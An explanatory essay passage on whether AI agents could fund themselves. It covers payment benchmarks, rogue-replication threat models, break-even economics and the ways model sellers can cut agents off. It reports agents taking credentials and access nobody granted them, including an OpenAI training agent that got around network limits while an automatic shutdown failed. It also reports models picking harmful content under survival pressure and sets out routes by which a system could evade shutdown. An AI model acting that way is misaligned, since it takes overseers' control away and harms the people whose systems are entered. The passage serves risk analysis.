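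The agent can't open an account in its own name because the law does not treat AI software as a person. When an agent causes harm, courts look for a developer or operator to hold responsible. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, similar to a company's, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. Legal status might also make an agent acceptable as a customer. But its developers could use that status to avoid liability, so Qu and colleagues prefer rules that let authorities freeze the agent's funds and still hold the people who benefit from the agent responsible.

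An agent with a wallet must also spend sensibly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The agents paid tiny amounts of real money through x402. They failed 175 of 960 attempts, most often by paying twice or paying more than the listed price. When a seller asked for a second payment for data an agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times.

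Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. This suggests that the best models can handle small payments reliably, although each model tried each task only once. The researchers' company, BlockRun, runs the service the agents used to reach the models, so it has an interest in agents that spend money.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models 76 financial research questions. Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.7 cents per question on data and $2.20 on tokens. All 12 models tended to spend more on the questions they answered badly. GPT-6 Astra missed 31% of the available marks on average, but 66% when questions are weighted by cost. An agent's biggest waste may therefore be money spent on tokens for problems it can't solve, rather than money lost to dishonest sellers.

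### Access without permission

An agent could use someone else's API key to buy tokens, as a human thief could, without money, an account or an identity document of its own. In 2026, AI developers reported several cases of agents using access nobody had given them. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported that in tests by UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused a credential that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that found developer keys for US Department of Education data, although the information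 they gathered was already public.

None of these reports describes an agent using credentials to buy tokens. An incident at OpenAI came closer, because the agent got help from another model. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was trying to find obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, it got around the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. It sent a simple test question and then 18 requests for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown failed, and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert.

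OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the training run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

The chatbot was a public service, and nothing suggests that the agent paid for it. The incident fits the argument that an agent can have reason to seek more thinking power whatever its goal. It doesn't show that the agent was seeking resources for other purposes, because the agent was trying to finish the task OpenAI had set.

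The delay also gives a sense of how much an unauthorised buyer could spend before someone intervened. A customer on Anthropic's Scale tier can use $64 of Fable 5.2 tokens a minute, excluding cache reads. Someone misusing that customer's key at full speed for two and a half hours would spend $9,600, enough for about 300 runs of the example job. The $200,000 monthly spend cap would not stop them.

### A system outside anyone's control

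In 2024, METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI systems support themselves and spread without human control. According to the summary in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a system would have to make money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when people tried to stop it. This scenario therefore depends on the copies being able to earn enough to pay for their computing power.

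Such a system need not escape from a laboratory. Qu and colleagues suggest that someone might release one deliberately, to make money or as an experiment. They describe four levels of independence:

1. A person supplies the agent's money, accounts and computing power, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but still depends on a particular host or account.
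3. The agent can start new copies on other machines faster than people shut them down.
4. The agent can also change its methods and software when conditions change.

They think the highest level is possible in the near term, but accept that no such agent exists yet partly because earning enough money is difficult.

UK AISI tests some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks required for financial services. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

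These tasks are simplified versions of what an AI system would have to do in the real world. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. A system would also need to complete these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, and a single failure ended the attempt, it would have about a 13% chance of completing all four.

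UK AISI therefore says the improvement occurs "only in controlled, simplified environments". It found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, but its report covers models released up to October 2025, before the 2026 incidents at OpenAI.

Software can pay for a server without an advanced model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that pay for their own servers and follow economic settings inherited from the agent that created them. In tests, the agents used replicas of the Bitcoin network and a market for rented servers. The tests show that software can automate the purchase, but not whether real customers would pay for the agents' services or real hosts would tolerate the agents.

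### When an agent can pay for itself

An agent can fund itself only if its net earnings per task exceed its token cost per task. For an agent that fails some of its attempts, this means that

p × w − e > c

where

- p is the share of attempts that a customer accepts and pays for;
- w is the payment for an accepted task, after any platform fees;
- e is the cost of everything except tokens, such as servers, tools and finding customers, per attempt;
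- c is the token cost of an attempt.

Qu and colleagues give a similar condition for a whole day or week, in which expected revenue must cover the cost of model use, tools, computing, payment fees and failed attempts.

Google tested several current models on 30 Android programming tasks and reported their success rates and costs. The table shows the lowest payment per accepted task that would cover the token costs, calculated from those figures and assuming no other costs. The first four rows use results from Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, and the last two use the November results for the open-weight models.

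| Model | Tasks passed | Token cost per attempt | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 40.0% | $52.50 | $131 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.3% | $38.34 | $103 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.3% | $3.32 | $11 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28.7% | $5.94 | $21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24.0% | $10.58 | $44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | $0.33 | $1.91 |

If customers paid $100 for each accepted task, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol would earn an average of $29.30 per attempt and spend $3.32 on tokens, leaving about $26 for other costs. An agent using Sonnet 5.5 would earn $40 per attempt but spend $52.50 on tokens, so it would lose money despite passing more tasks.

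These figures are imprecise because 30 tasks is a small sample. The success rate for Sonnet 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 56%, which would put its break-even payment between $94 and $219.

Token costs on the cheaper models are low enough that an agent's main difficulty may be finding customers. A benchmark supplies a well-defined task, whereas a freelancer has to win the work, understand what the client wants and deliver it in full. An agent that fails 70% of its jobs would also struggle to keep its clients.

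Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which leading agents completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent that spent $10 on each attempt would spend $400 per accepted project. The test dates from 2025, and newer models may do much better.

A simpler business can earn less and still cover its token costs. Qu and colleagues also cite a developer's claim that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. If each post had 1,000 words, or about 1,333 output tokens, writing one would cost 5.3 cents on Fable 5.2 and less than a tenth of a cent on Haiku 5.5, not counting drafts and reasoning. But one profitable week reported by the developer doesn't show that the income would last, especially if other agents copied the idea.

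An agent doesn't have to be good at everything to support itself. Qu and colleagues point out that it could specialise in one profitable kind of work, or operate only when it had enough money. In Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, Fable 5.2 passed 57% of the financial research questions at an average cost of $2.21 per question. It would break even by selling passing answers for $3.90 each, if it could find buyers who could recognise a good answer.

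Rogue replication requires much higher earnings than keeping one copy running. Suppose a self-replicating system rents an eight-chip server at an illustrative price of $720 a day and earns $1,000 a day. It has $280 a day left, so it needs 77 days to save the $21,600 for another server's first month. If people shut down each copy after an average of 60 days, the number of copies falls. If each copy instead earns $2,000 a day, it can pay for another after 17 days, and the number grows.

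An agent under pressure to cover its costs may also behave worse. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimising for revenue could discover that illegal work pays better. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested a related effect by having models choose memes to sell in a simulated market. All the models chose harmful memes substantially more often when told that their economic survival was at stake. Leading models acknowledged the harm in their reasoning before choosing such a meme when pressure was low, but mentioned it less when pressure was high. A simulated market can't show how often agents would act this way with real customers, but the result suggests that training against harmful behaviour may be less effective when an agent has to cover its own costs.

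### Buying greater capability

The argument that an AI agent could buy greater capability starts from the self-funding condition, which is that the agent earns more than it spends. It can use the surplus to rent more copies of a model or a stronger one. If the extra thinking helps it earn more, it can repeat the process without designing a better model or owning any chips.

That extra capability can cost more than it earns. In the Android tests, switching from GPT-6.1 Sol to Sonnet 5.5 raised the success rate by 10.7 percentage points and the token cost by $49.18 per attempt. The switch pays off only if an accepted task is worth more than $460. An agent doing less valuable work would earn more by staying with Sol and taking on more tasks, as long as it had enough customers. So the loop needs a steady supply of valuable work as well as a better model to rent.

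The seller can also see the work and stop it, as Anthropic did with the suspected spies and the distillers. UK AISI notes that closed models are easier to monitor and protect against misuse than open-weight models.

This objection is strongest when the AI's work is recognisably harmful. If an agent writes ordinary software for customers, its requests would look much like millions of legitimate ones, and the API seller might have no reason to ask whether a person controls it. Identity checks help only if someone reviews what a verified account does afterwards, because an owner can pass the check and then leave the agent unattended. Even alert staff may take time to act, as OpenAI's staff did in September.

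A rented model may also fail to serve the renter's goals. It comes with its developer's training and safeguards, so it may refuse a request that reveals a plan to escape human control, which would leave a record that the developer could investigate. A model that doesn't refuse may still act on habits from its training. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad business decisions because its training to be helpful led it to treat customers like friends.

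However, a rented model, like a human contractor, can do useful work without sharing the buyer's goals. A request to repair code or summarise a document reveals little about its purpose, and usually doesn't show whether it came from a person or another program. The objection applies more to an AI that uses a rented model to plan over a long period, since it would have to tell the model more about the purpose.

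Renting more copies of the same model may also increase ability less than proportionally. Claudius and its manager failed to correct each other's errors partly because they ran on the same model. Models from different developers might catch more of each other's mistakes, but the buyer would need access to more sellers.

Every rented copy also depends on the seller's machines and stops working if the seller closes the agent's account. The risk is greater if the agent itself runs on a closed model, because the developer can then switch off the agent as well as the copies it has rented. An agent running on Fable 5 in June 2026 would have stopped working when Anthropic withdrew the model, however much money it had.

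Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread its work across several companies and countries, so central control makes independent agents rarer but cannot prevent them entirely. This argument is more convincing for open-weight models, which have many hosts, than for the most capable closed models.

An AI system trying to avoid human control might therefore prefer to run its own model, which no seller could switch off, or to use stolen access, which it could do without paying until someone noticed.

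Even with these alternatives, an agent has reasons to rent, because open-weight models are still weaker on many tasks and expensive to host. An agent with $100 a day couldn't afford a server at $720 a day, but it could buy 11 runs of the example job on Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot or three on Fable 5.2 from Anthropic. An AI system with little money would therefore have the most reason to rent from sellers that can stop it, and could afford to leave them only after earning much more.
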